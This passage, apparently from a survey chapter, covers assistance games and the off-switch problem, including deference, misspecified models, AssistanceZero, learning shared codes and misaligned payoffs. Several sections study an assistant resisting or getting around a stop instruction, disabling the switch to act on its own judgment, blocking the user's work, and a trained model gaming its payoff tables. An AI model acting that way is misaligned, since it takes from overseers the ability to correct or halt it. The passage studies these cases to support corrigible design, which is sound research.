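Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the assistant learn from the user's earlier choices, such as comparisons between risotto recipes. They ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant saw 30 noisy comparisons and then decided whether to act, stop or defer to the user. A version that kept only its single best estimate of the user's preferences never deferred. Three versions that also represented their uncertainty did defer, and their results were similar even though two used rough approximations. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models with no measure of uncertainty. This is sound advice, but the measure helps only if it is roughly accurate.

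The proof also assumes that deciding takes no effort from the user. Suppose that reviewing a proposal lowers the shared payoff by 1. With a perfect user and stakes of +10 and −10, the assistant should then act without deferring once p is above 0.9. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when communication lowers the payoff, an assistant that is certain of the user's preferences never defers, even to a rational user. They suggest that users who value the off switch should not penalise messages to the assistant. But reviewing proposals takes time, and an assistant built to ignore this would interrupt people too often. If a designer wants more deference than the payoffs justify, it seems better to require it for particular actions than to leave the user's time out of the payoffs.

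Another assumption is that the assistant can learn about U only from the user's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with other sources of information might have reason to disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

### When the assistant knows something the user doesn't

In the original game, the user knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the best assistant may act without deferring even when the user is perfectly rational.

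In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant has a piece of code that is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The user knows only the version, and the assistant knows only the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has these payoffs:

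| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code fails on version 2.0 without crashing it. If the assistant always defers, the user must decide from the version alone. Running the code has an average payoff of 2 on version 2.0 and −1 on version 1.0, so the user allows it only on 2.0, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

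The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and defers only when the code is modern. The user still allows the code only on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, the highest possible without communication. The earlier proof fails because the user can compare only the *average* payoff with 0, not U itself. A user with version 1.0 would therefore veto legacy code that works.

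If the user knows everything the assistant knows, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always defers. If the assistant knows everything the user knows, there is one in which it never does. It would be natural to expect deference to increase steadily between these extremes as the user learns more, but Garber and colleagues show that it can fall. Their counterexample has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

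| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always defers to the user, who allows the code only on version 2.0, and the payoff is 1. If the user sees the whole number, the best assistant runs type A without asking and defers only on type B, and the payoff rises to 4/3. The user can then infer that any proposed code is type B, which is useful to allow on version 1.1. If the assistant proposed both types, a user with version 1.1 would have to allow type A as well in order to allow type B. By running type A without asking, the assistant accepts a loss of 2 on version 1.1 in return for a gain of 1 on version 1.0.

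The assistant could avoid the problem by telling the user the type of code. In the first example, the user could then allow exactly the code that works, and always deferring would yield (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is always an optimal policy pair in which it defers every time. If the user can do the same, there is also an optimal pair in which the assistant never defers, since it then has all the information.

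Limited communication can have the opposite effect. The next table adapts one of their examples, with one payoff raised from 2 to 3 so that no two policies tie for best. The user knows which of four equally likely systems is running, and the assistant knows which of three programs it has.

| | Program 1 (25%) | Program 2 (25%) | Program 3 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 20 | −40 | −2 |
| System 2 | −40 | 20 | −2 |
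| System 3 | −40 | −40 | 3 |
| System 4 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

If the assistant can't send the user any information, its best policy is to always defer, for a payoff of 7.5. If it can choose between two messages, it should use them to tell the user whether it has program 1 or program 2, because confusing those two can lose 40 points. That leaves no message for program 3, so the assistant runs that program without deferring, which never loses more than 2 points. The payoff rises to 9.875, but the assistant defers only half the time. With three messages, it can identify every program, so it always defers again, for a payoff of 10.375.

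Added messages, like any other extra information, can't lower the optimal payoff, but they can reduce deference, which is only a means to that payoff. In this example, though, the assistant has little incentive to stop deferring, since with two messages it would still get 9.75 by always deferring. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. A software assistant can usually add "this code works only on version 1.0" to its proposal, so the problem seems most serious when the relevant facts are too numerous or too technical for the user to take in.

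### When the assistant's model is wrong

The policy pair is optimal according to the model's payoff function. Garber and colleagues point out that this function may leave out some of what the user wants, so a policy that avoids the user's veto may be worse than it looks. The assistant's probabilities may also be wrong.

Suppose the user errs 10 per cent of the time and the stakes are again +10 and −10. If the action is good with probability 0.6 but an overconfident assistant puts this at 0.95, it will act for an expected payoff of 2 when deferring would yield 5, a loss of 3 points. If the probability is really 0.95 and an underconfident assistant puts it at 0.6, it will defer for 8.5 when acting would yield 9, a loss of only half a point. With this user, deferring unnecessarily can never lose more than 1 point, however wrong the assistant's belief is, whereas acting on a wrong belief can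 lose far more. A designer who doubts the assistant's probabilities therefore has good reason to favour deference, as long as users are reliable and can decide quickly.

An assistant can be too uncertain about what the user wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated customers who gave an assistant noisy information about their preferences. The average payoff was highest when the assistant's uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule implied, and exaggerated uncertainty did more harm when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

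An assistant can also be wrong about which features of the options matter to the user. For example, it might rank flights only by price and duration for a user who needs step-free boarding. When the user repeatedly orders flights that look too expensive or too slow, the assistant treats those orders as mistakes. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, an assistant whose model left out relevant features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the assistant more obedient, because it had more ways to explain an order, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Designers should therefore include a feature when they are unsure whether users care about it.

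Milli and colleagues recommend that the assistant use the maximum likelihood estimate of the user's intent, which is the intent that makes the user's orders most probable, regardless of how common that intent is. This assistant follows a user's first order as long as some intent in its model would make that order the best choice. It also chooses the same actions if it has the wrong value of β for a noisily rational user, whereas that error can change the actions of the assistant that would be optimal if its model were correct.

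This method also provides a test for missing features. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action using an estimate from that order alone. If it often would have chosen differently, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check raised the payoff when features were missing and did not lower it in the long run when none were.

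Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more general reasons why an assistant might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain of learning what the user actually prefers. The proof rules out both by assuming that the assistant maximises expected payoff and that the user's decision reliably reveals whether U is positive.

Uncertainty about the user's intent does not protect against an error elsewhere in the assistant's model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with an example in which the intent θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. One assistant in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus. This assistant calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever θ is. Nothing the user says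 about θ can change its choice, and it has no reason to obey an instruction to stop. The error and θ = 1 occur together in 5 per cent of cases, and each of these results in a loss of 50, which is enough to make the average payoff negative whatever the user does.

If the programmers instead write a separate rule that makes the assistant stop when told to, the user can order the safe action and halt any assistant that starts on the risky one. The expected payoff is then 0.9, since nine assistants in ten earn 1 and the tenth earns 0. Carey argues that safety should depend on a small component like this, which programmers can check, rather than on every part of the assistant's beliefs and payoff function being correct. The rule still fails if the faulty assistant can find a way around the point where the user could stop it. In the folder example, this favours having the file system itself require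 confirmation before a permanent deletion, so that the user keeps a veto even if the assistant is wrongly confident.

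## Whether good joint play can be computed or learned

A page of arithmetic is enough to find the optimal policy pair in the folder game. The search is much harder in larger games because the number of possible policies grows far faster than the size of the game.

### Why the best pair is hard to find

A policy for several steps must specify an action for every history of observations the player might have. Suppose two players each have two actions and make one of two possible observations after each step. Over three steps, a player may have to act after any of 7 histories (1 + 2 + 4), so each player has 2⁷ = 128 policies, and there are 16,384 pairs of policies. Over ten steps there are 1,023 histories, and the number of policies for one player has 308 digits.

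Nobody can compare that many pairs, and no shortcut works in every case. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that solving a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more players. NP is the class of problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. In NEXP, checking may take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. That can happen here because a solution lists an action for every history, so it can itself be exponentially long. "Complete" means that the problem is in NEXP and is as hard as anything else in it. NEXP-complete problems are known to have no fast method that solves every case, while it is still unknown whether all NP problems have one.

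*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that exact methods may need doubly exponential time in practice. If the game has no last step, no algorithm can always find the exact optimum, but the paper's method gets within any chosen margin of it in finite time.

Settling for a locally optimal solution helps only a little, because even that is NP-hard to find, according to *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007). *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) examines restrictions that make such games easier to solve, such as requiring that neither player's actions affect what the other observes. That restriction doesn't suit assistance, because a user types a request in order to change what the assistant observes.

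These results all concern the worst case. Some kinds of assistance game can be much easier, especially when only the intent is hidden.

### A shortcut when only the intent is hidden

At every step, the coordinator that reduces CIRL to a POMDP chooses an action for the assistant and a rule that gives the user's action for each possible intent. With |Aᵁ| user actions, |Aᴬ| assistant actions and |Θ| intents, there are |Aᵁ|^|Θ| × |Aᴬ| choices per step, which grows exponentially with the number of intents.

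Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the rules. A plan for the assistant already includes its response to each thing the user might do. The user knows the intent and sees the state, so for each intent the computer can work out which user action would be best under that plan. It then fills in that action and ignores all the others. If a plan's value depends on the state s and the intent θ, the calculation is:

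value of the plan = payoff now + γ × (the highest expected value of continuing the plan, over all the user's actions)

This leaves only |Aᴬ| choices at each step, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal, much as a Stackelberg equilibrium is optimal when the players share a payoff. The method also works for a noisily rational user. In that case, the computer averages the values of the user's actions, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities, instead of taking the highest value.

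They timed it on their cooking game with two ingredients, in which each player can prepare either ingredient or do nothing.

| Possible recipes | Coordinator's choices per step | Time, standard method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
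| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients increased the difficulty more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Larger versions required combining even the new method with approximate search.

The shortcut works only if the user sees everything the assistant sees. In the folder game, the user can't tell whether a backup exists, so they can't know exactly how the assistant will respond to a request. The best request then depends on the user's beliefs as well as their intent, and the difficulty of the general problem applies again.

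### AssistanceZero

Six recipes are very few compared with what people might ask of a real assistant. *AssistanceZero* studies a much larger game, set in the block-building video game Minecraft. The user wants a particular house, but the assistant can't see the plan. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten types of block (counting air), which gives more than 20,000 possible actions and over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier assistance games. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the shared payoff, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

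The researchers made the problem manageable by fixing a model of the user and looking for the assistant's best response to it. They first tried PPO, a standard method that improves a policy by trial and error. With basic PPO, the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so the clearest pattern in the data was that building loses points. The payoff also depended on what the simulated user did, which made it hard to tell which of the assistant's own actions had helped. Training can therefore make an assistant extremely unassertive, even where acting would raise the payoff.

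One attempted remedy was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed. This helped slightly, but the user and assistant then no longer shared a payoff. The researchers warn that such an assistant might have a reason to stop the user from building so it could place the blocks itself.

The paper's own method separates predicting the user's goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero is given the rules, including how to determine the winner, whereas an assistant is given neither the payoff function nor the user's next move. The method therefore trains a neural network to predict both. The network estimates the probability of each type of block at each grid position in the finished house, and the search uses these estimates to value possible actions.

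| Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

These results come from tests with a simulated user, on houses the assistant hadn't seen in training. AssistanceZero did just as well with its search turned off after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play.

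The choice of user model mattered too. The researchers recorded five people building houses and compared eight models with their actions. Two models that tried only to maximize the payoff, one of them close to the Boltzmann model, predicted people's actions very badly and built too fast. After ten minutes they had finished 99 to 100 per cent of the house, while people had finished 80 per cent. A model that only imitated people predicted their actions best, but its small errors accumulated, and it had finished only 41 per cent. Adding search to imitation kept nearly the same accuracy and raised the figure to 75 per cent. Assistants trained with these combined models worked best overall across different simulated users, and those trained with the two payoff-maximizing models worked worst, which is a good reason not to rely on the Boltzmann model alone for long tasks.

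In a study, sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the user removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

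This is the strongest evidence so far that an assistance game can be solved at a useful size, but the comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The imitator's examples of helping came from nine recorded sessions, while assistants based on language models learn from far more. The solution is also only a best response to a fixed user model. Training did not search for a better way for both players to behave, such as a code in which the first block shows which type of house the user wants.

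### Learning a code over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, published in July 2026, deals with both players' policies at once. The user and assistant play T rounds. In each round, the user has a new intent θ and moves first, and both players receive the same payoff, between 0 and 1. The assistant sees this payoff but not what another response would have earned.

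The paper measures success by *assistance regret*:

regret = α × (total payoff of the best fixed policy pair, chosen with hindsight) − (total payoff the players actually received)

In a version of the swipe game where there is always a backup, a right action scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Over 1,000 requests, of which 700 are for deletion, players with a shared code would score 1,000. Players who never settle on a code and always delete the files score 700. With α = 1, their regret is 300, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Learning here means that regret grows less than proportionally, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

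The paper gives a learning method for each player that achieves this with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on how the user will encode a new policy in a sequence of actions, the regret grows as T^(1/2), and halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can achieve a slower rate of regret growth than T^(1/2).

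The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the game. In the swipe example, always deleting earns 70 per cent of the best total, so players could satisfy the guarantee without learning a code. With ten equally likely intents, each needing a different response, an assistant that ignored the user would earn only 10 per cent. If the user had ten signals, the guarantee would ensure at least 63 per cent in the long run.

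A better share is out of reach for any efficient algorithm unless RP = NP. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve while making only one kind of error, and few researchers expect it to contain all of NP. The proof uses games in which the user has fewer signals than intents. Imagine a device with two buttons, six equally likely intents and three possible responses:

| Response | Intents it satisfies |
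|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 |
| Y | 4, 5, 6 |
| Z | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The players have to choose a response for each button. X and Y together satisfy all six intents. Z satisfies the most intents on its own, four, but pairing it with X or Y brings the total to only five. With hundreds of responses and dozens of buttons, this becomes the maximum coverage problem, choosing a fixed number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best coverage is NP-hard. Always adding the set that covers the most new items guarantees that share, because with k sets to choose, each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best total. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of that total, which is always below 1/e.

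This limit may matter less than it seems for software with a text box. A user who can type a sentence has far more signals than intents, so the particular difficulty in the proof does not arise, though the players still have to learn what each sentence means.

### Why one side should hold still

Computing a good pair of policies doesn't guarantee that two separate learners will reach it. Suppose the assistant reads the user's code backwards, and after each mistake the user reverses the code and the assistant reverses its reading. They are still mismatched, and this can go on forever. If only one of them changes, they match after one mistake.

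The paper's two learning methods put this into practice. The user calculates a good policy for each player from the intents so far, and then follows the user's half. The assistant keeps a separate record for each user action of which responses have worked, and can abandon an old favourite when results change. The paper proves that the total regret is at most the sum of three parts:

- the regret of the user's calculated pairs, if both players had followed them exactly
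- what the assistant loses while catching up each time the user's policy changes
- a small allowance for the chance that the user changes policy unusually often.

The second part grows with the number of policy changes, so the user should change policy rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly. In the paper's method, the number of changes grows only at about the square root of the number of rounds.

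The theorem's assumptions about the assistant are fairly realistic, since the assistant needs to know only its own options and the payoff after each round, although in practice it usually has to guess the payoff from signs such as whether the user pressed undo. The assumptions about the user are unrealistic, because they require the user to optimize repeatedly over possible policies, which people won't do during a task like clearing a folder. The theorem therefore shows that two well-designed programs could learn to cooperate, and it gives designers a reason to keep one side stable, but it doesn't predict what people will do.

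It also assumes that the sequence of intents is fixed in advance. The guarantee fails if intents can depend on earlier play. With three intents and two signals, an opponent who always chose the intent the players were most likely to get wrong could make them score at least 1/6 of a point less per round than the best fixed pair. A user who keeps retrying whatever failed last time might cause a milder version of this effect. The paper leaves open the case where the assistant also has private information, as in the original folder game.

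### Do people adapt to the assistant?

People may not change their behaviour much to suit a particular assistant. In the pilot study by Malik and colleagues, many participants said they acted similarly with the pragmatic and the literal program. One said that with both, she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

In an early experiment on adaptation, the assistant knew the payoffs and the user had to learn them, the reverse of the usual roles. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), 60 people cleared a table with a robot three times. The shared payoff was the number of objects that ended up in the bins. Participants didn't know that the robot could knock a bin off the table if nobody moved the bin, or that the robot couldn't lift the farther of two bottles while that bottle was full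 of water.

| Robot's action | User clears cups | User also moves a bin | User also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If both players knew this table, a single round would have equilibria with payoffs of 2, 3 and 4. The robot's task was to lead the user to the equilibrium with a payoff of 4. In the model, users at first only clear the cups, and after seeing a robot action fail, they learn the right response to it with probability 0.9. Over three rounds, doing nothing earns 6 in total, picking up the nearer bottle each time earns about 6.8, and trying for both bottles each time earns about 7.6, despite earning nothing in the first round. The robot should therefore fail on purpose at the start.

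The researchers compared this robot with one that expected users to learn the whole table from any one failure. The second robot began with the nearer bottle, then went for both in the next round, when most users still did not know that the other bottle was too heavy. The first robot's total payoff was 42 per cent higher on average. The advantage was 52 per cent in another version, where the experimenter asked users after each round what they would do next and told the robot whether they had learned.

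People learned somewhat more slowly than the model predicted. In the second round with the first robot, 73 per cent emptied the bottle, compared with the predicted 90 per cent, but by the third round everyone did. The players therefore reached the best equilibrium, though with help from the experimenter, who explained that the robot's motors had exceeded their limits. A robot that could say "please empty the far bottle" wouldn't have needed to waste the first round.

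Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, tested the more usual case, in which only the user knows the shared payoff. Their 140 participants, recruited online, moved a mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's radius showed a cost that depended on the user's position h and on a number m chosen by the assistant:

cost = ½h² + ½m²

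The cost is lowest at h = 0 and m = 0, which is also the only equilibrium. The assistant received the user's movements but never the cost. In the simplest version, it learned from pairs of ten-second trials, first holding m still and then letting it follow the mouse.

Suppose the assistant starts with m at 0.6 and correctly believes that the user's best position is 0. While m stays still, the user does best to stay at 0. When m follows the mouse, the user can move to −0.3, which brings m down to 0.3 and halves the cost from 0.18 to 0.09. The assistant learns from this movement which way to correct m, so it takes 0.3 as its new starting point. If users respond perfectly, each further pair of trials halves the error again.

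The results with real users closely matched the simulations. Eighty people played the simplest version of the game, and 20 played each of three versions in which one or both sides controlled two numbers. In all four, the assistant's estimates converged on the optimum within ten repetitions. Participants only had to find a good response while the assistant's policy stayed fixed for 10 to 25 seconds. They didn't have to teach or understand the assistant. This arrangement suits people better than the method that requires the user to plan for both players.

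The task was unusually easy in other ways. The experimenters chose the cost and displayed it continuously, but users of real software have no such measure of how well things are going. The game also had only one equilibrium, so the experiment can't show whether people and an assistant would settle on the same code when several are possible.

In an earlier experiment from the same group, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave the user and the algorithm different but not opposed costs. The algorithm kept adjusting its action to reduce its own cost, at one of five speeds. The researchers predicted that play would end near the Nash equilibrium if the algorithm adapted slowly, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the user as leader if it adapted fast. Their reasoning was that a user can treat a slow algorithm's action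 as fixed, but can learn how a fast one reacts and take advantage of that.

The results matched the prediction in three versions with a circle like the one above, each with 30 participants. In the version where each side controlled two numbers, people's typical positions moved from near the Nash equilibrium to near the Stackelberg equilibrium as the algorithm got faster, and their costs fell. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) had already found the same pattern in a one-dimensional game.

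Another 30 people saw a small map of the costs around their current position instead of the circle. The extra information moved their choices towards the Nash equilibrium, and at a middle speed their costs rose. The map showed what each nearby move would cost if the algorithm stayed where it was, so it misled them whenever the algorithm reacted. A preview of a command's effect could mislead users in the same way if it leaves out what the assistant will do next.

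When the players share a cost function with a single lowest point, the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria are the same, so the speed of adaptation affects only how soon the players get there. In a game with several equilibria, such as the one with swipes, the speed could still affect which code they learn, or whether they learn one at all.

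## What happens when the payoffs are not fully aligned

Assistance games assume that the user and the assistant share the same payoff. This assumption can fail in at least four ways, all possible in the folder example. The company that runs the assistant may sell storage and so prefer archiving to deletion. The designers may have given the assistant a faulty copy of the user's payoff that gives too little weight to lost files. The user may want the clutter gone today but need the files next year. Or two colleagues may share the folder and want different things done with it.

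### How a small gap spoils communication

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study an informed sender and a receiver who want slightly different actions. They show that the sender will report only a range containing the true value, and that the reports can be more informative when their preferences are closer.

Suppose a user wants an answer whose ideal length is equally likely to be anything from 200 to 1,200 words. The provider pays for the computing, so the assistant's ideal length is 100 words shorter than the user's. Each player's loss is the square of the difference between the answer's length and their own ideal. If the 1,000-word range is scaled to 1, the two ideals differ by b = 0.1.

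If the assistant believed every request, a user who wanted 500 words would ask for 600. An assistant that expected this would subtract another 100 words, and users would then exaggerate more. Exact requests therefore can't keep their meaning, but "short" and "long" can. The assistant responds to each word with the average length wanted by the users who say it, minus 100. The user at the cutoff must be equally far from both responses. If x is the cutoff's distance from the lower end of the range, then:

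x = ½ × [(x/2 − b) + ((1 + x)/2 − b)], which gives x = (1 − 4b)/2 = 0.3

The cutoff is therefore 500 words. Users who say "short" get 250 words and users who say "long" get 750.

A third message can't carry meaning. *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides (Wolitzky, 2024), derives the general rule that each range is 4b wider than the one below it, or 400 words here. Three ranges would need more than 0 + 400 + 800 = 1,200 words, and only 1,000 are available.

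The same rule gives the best equilibrium for smaller gaps. The typical miss in this table is the root-mean-square distance between the length the user wants and the length they get.

| Gap between ideal lengths | Most messages that can carry meaning | User's typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 0 words |
| 1 word | 22 | 18 words |
| 10 words | 7 | 58 words |
| 100 words | 2 | 202 words |

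With no gap, users can state exactly what they want and the assistant can believe them. This isn't guaranteed because, as in the swipe game, there is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the typical miss is 289 words.

When the user's and the assistant's ideal lengths differ by 100 words, an assistant that knew the user's ideal would miss it by only 100. The rest of the harm comes from lost information, which also hurts the assistant, since it typically misses its own ideal by 176 words. If the assistant had to write whatever length the user asked for, the user's miss would fall to 0 and the assistant's to 100. A provider whose aim differs slightly from the user's can therefore gain by giving up control, as long as users believe it has done so.

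The gap matters less when the possible intents are far apart. If users only ever wanted 200, 450, 700 or 950 words, they could all be honest despite a gap of 100 words, because asking for the next length up would turn a miss of 100 words into one of 150. "Delete" and "keep" are also far apart, so a slight bias in the assistant wouldn't give users a reason to say one when they mean the other.

### When the provider has its own payoff

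Providers may also care about how often people use an assistant. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes a "corporate" strategy, in which the assistant suggests whatever the user is most likely to accept, and notes that companies charging per use profit from frequent interaction. If such an assistant knows a rational user's preferences exactly, it can suggest any improvement, however small, because the user will accept it. A user who makes mistakes gets better suggestions, because that user is most likely to accept the largest improvement.

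In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a language model using separate payoffs for the user and the model. In their opening example, a vague question and a direct answer give each player a payoff of 1, and neither gains by changing alone. A detailed question, followed by an answer that offers to go further, gives each player 3. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has an incentive to abandon the outcome that is better for both. But they also describe the second outcome as the best for each player. If so, neither has a reason to leave it, and the game is a coordination problem.

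Before answering, the model writes out a table of payoffs and looks for the combination with the highest joint payoff, √(U × L), where U is the user's payoff and L is the model's. Payoffs of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 score only 0.3. Training rewards the model by the same formula. Half of U is answer quality, and the rest rewards short answers and quick reasoning. In L, quality counts for 40 per cent and brevity for 20 per cent. The other 40 per cent rewards the model for setting out and solving its payoff table properly, which no provider would value for its own sake.

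The researchers also discouraged tables that gave both players identical payoffs, because the model had sometimes made the payoffs identical for every outcome. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a designer assumes that users and assistants have different interests, but it can't show that they do.

The results below compare GTAlign with the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on the user's payoff alone.

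| Task | User's payoff, trained on U alone | User's payoff, GTAlign | Joint payoff, trained on U alone | Joint payoff, GTAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.378 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.500 |
| Writing | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.558 | 0.590 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.735 | 0.656 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| Safety | 0.751 | 0.622 | 0.550 | 0.714 |

GTAlign had the highest joint payoff on all four tasks, but training on U alone gave users a higher payoff on three of them. GTAlign's answers scored higher for quality on all four, so the U-only model's advantage seems to have come from shorter, faster answers. Three people who rated answers for satisfaction gave GTAlign an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a model trained only to imitate good answers. They didn't rate the model trained on U alone, so their ratings can't show whether including the model's payoff in training helps users.

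The provider can also edit the payoff table while the model is reasoning. In one example, the model asked a clarifying question under a flat subscription, but answered directly after the researchers changed the table to reflect a charge for each piece of text. Zhu and colleagues warn that a provider could do this to steer users towards whatever is most profitable. They argue that an explicit table makes this easier to detect, but that is true only if somebody outside the company can see the table. The formula doesn't offer much protection either, because it gives payoffs of 0.25 for the user and 1 for the model the same score as 0.5 for each.

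### When the assistant's copy of the payoff is wrong

A mistake in the assistant's payoff function is harder to deal with than a known conflict because it may go unnoticed. The theorems about deference don't apply to Carey's example of an assistant with a wrong sign in its payoff function. They assume that the assistant draws correct conclusions about the user's intent, but an assistant with this error will draw wrong conclusions even from perfect evidence.

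Testing an assistant's predictions of the user's actions might not reveal a flaw in its program. Carey describes an assistant whose program treats a better action and a worse one as the same action, and always performs the worse one. Suppose it records both archiving and deleting as "clear". It correctly predicts "clear" each time the user archives one of ten folders, then deletes the eleventh. Milli and colleagues proposed having the assistant obey at first and compare the user's orders with its own choices, but this check would not detect the flaw.

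Designers could instead reward the assistant for stopping when told to. If they make the reward large, assistants that work properly will stop as well, and the user will get nothing from any of them. A more careful method gives the assistant exactly the payoff it expected from carrying on, so it has no reason to resist. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the stop instruction slightly lowers the assistant's payoff but fails if it slightly raises it. An assistant might gain by reusing the off switch's computing resources.

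Later papers rank the assistant's objectives instead of adding them up. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction across a class of problems that includes actions for switching off and for tampering with rewards. It therefore puts safety objectives ahead of the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also ranks obeying a shutdown instruction first. A bonus of 100 points for obeying would outweigh a task worth 10 points, but not eleven such tasks. Under a strict ranking, obeying comes first however much work is at stake. The assistant still has to recognise the instruction, so the ranking could also fail if a program confused stopping with some other action.

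### When one user wants two things

Suppose a program has a fault. A quick patch scores 8 for the user's wish to finish today and 2 for the wish to avoid trouble later. A proper repair scores 4 and 7. If the user gives weight w to finishing today, the patch is better when:

8w + 2(1 − w) > 4w + 7(1 − w), which means w > 5/9

A user whose weight drifts between 0.5 and 0.6 will choose the repair on some days and the patch on others. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that, under a similar model of wavering, a rational user looks like someone who makes random mistakes. An assistant that is certain of its own estimate then has no reason to defer, so it will take over the decisions that the user finds hardest.

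The paper addresses this by allowing *incomplete preferences*, in which the user can decline to rank two options and the assistant keeps a separate score for each wish. In a demonstration, a program learned two hidden scores from 100 choices among 60 options, well enough to reproduce those choices. The paper also proves that, if the user is rational, neither acting nor stopping is better than deferring under the ranking rules the paper considers. This is weaker than the original result for the off-switch game, because the assistant may be unable to rank deferring against acting.

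The same paper criticises the usual way of training language models on human preferences, in which people must pick one of two answers even if they can't rank them. Adding a "can't decide" button would be an easy improvement, but an assistant would still need a rule for what to do when a user presses it.

This helps when the user feels the conflict while choosing, but it helps less when the user always follows the present wish. Someone who always chooses the patch and always regrets it will look consistent, so an assistant that learns only from those choices can't discover the user's longer-term interest. It would need other evidence, such as what the user says about the patch a month later.

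### When several users share an assistant

A single user has no reason to mislead an assistant that maximises that user's payoff. This changes when a second user arrives. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study an assistant that tries to maximise a combined payoff for several users, such as the total, and has to infer what each of them wants. Suppose two users share an assistant and their real payoffs are:

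| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second user | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

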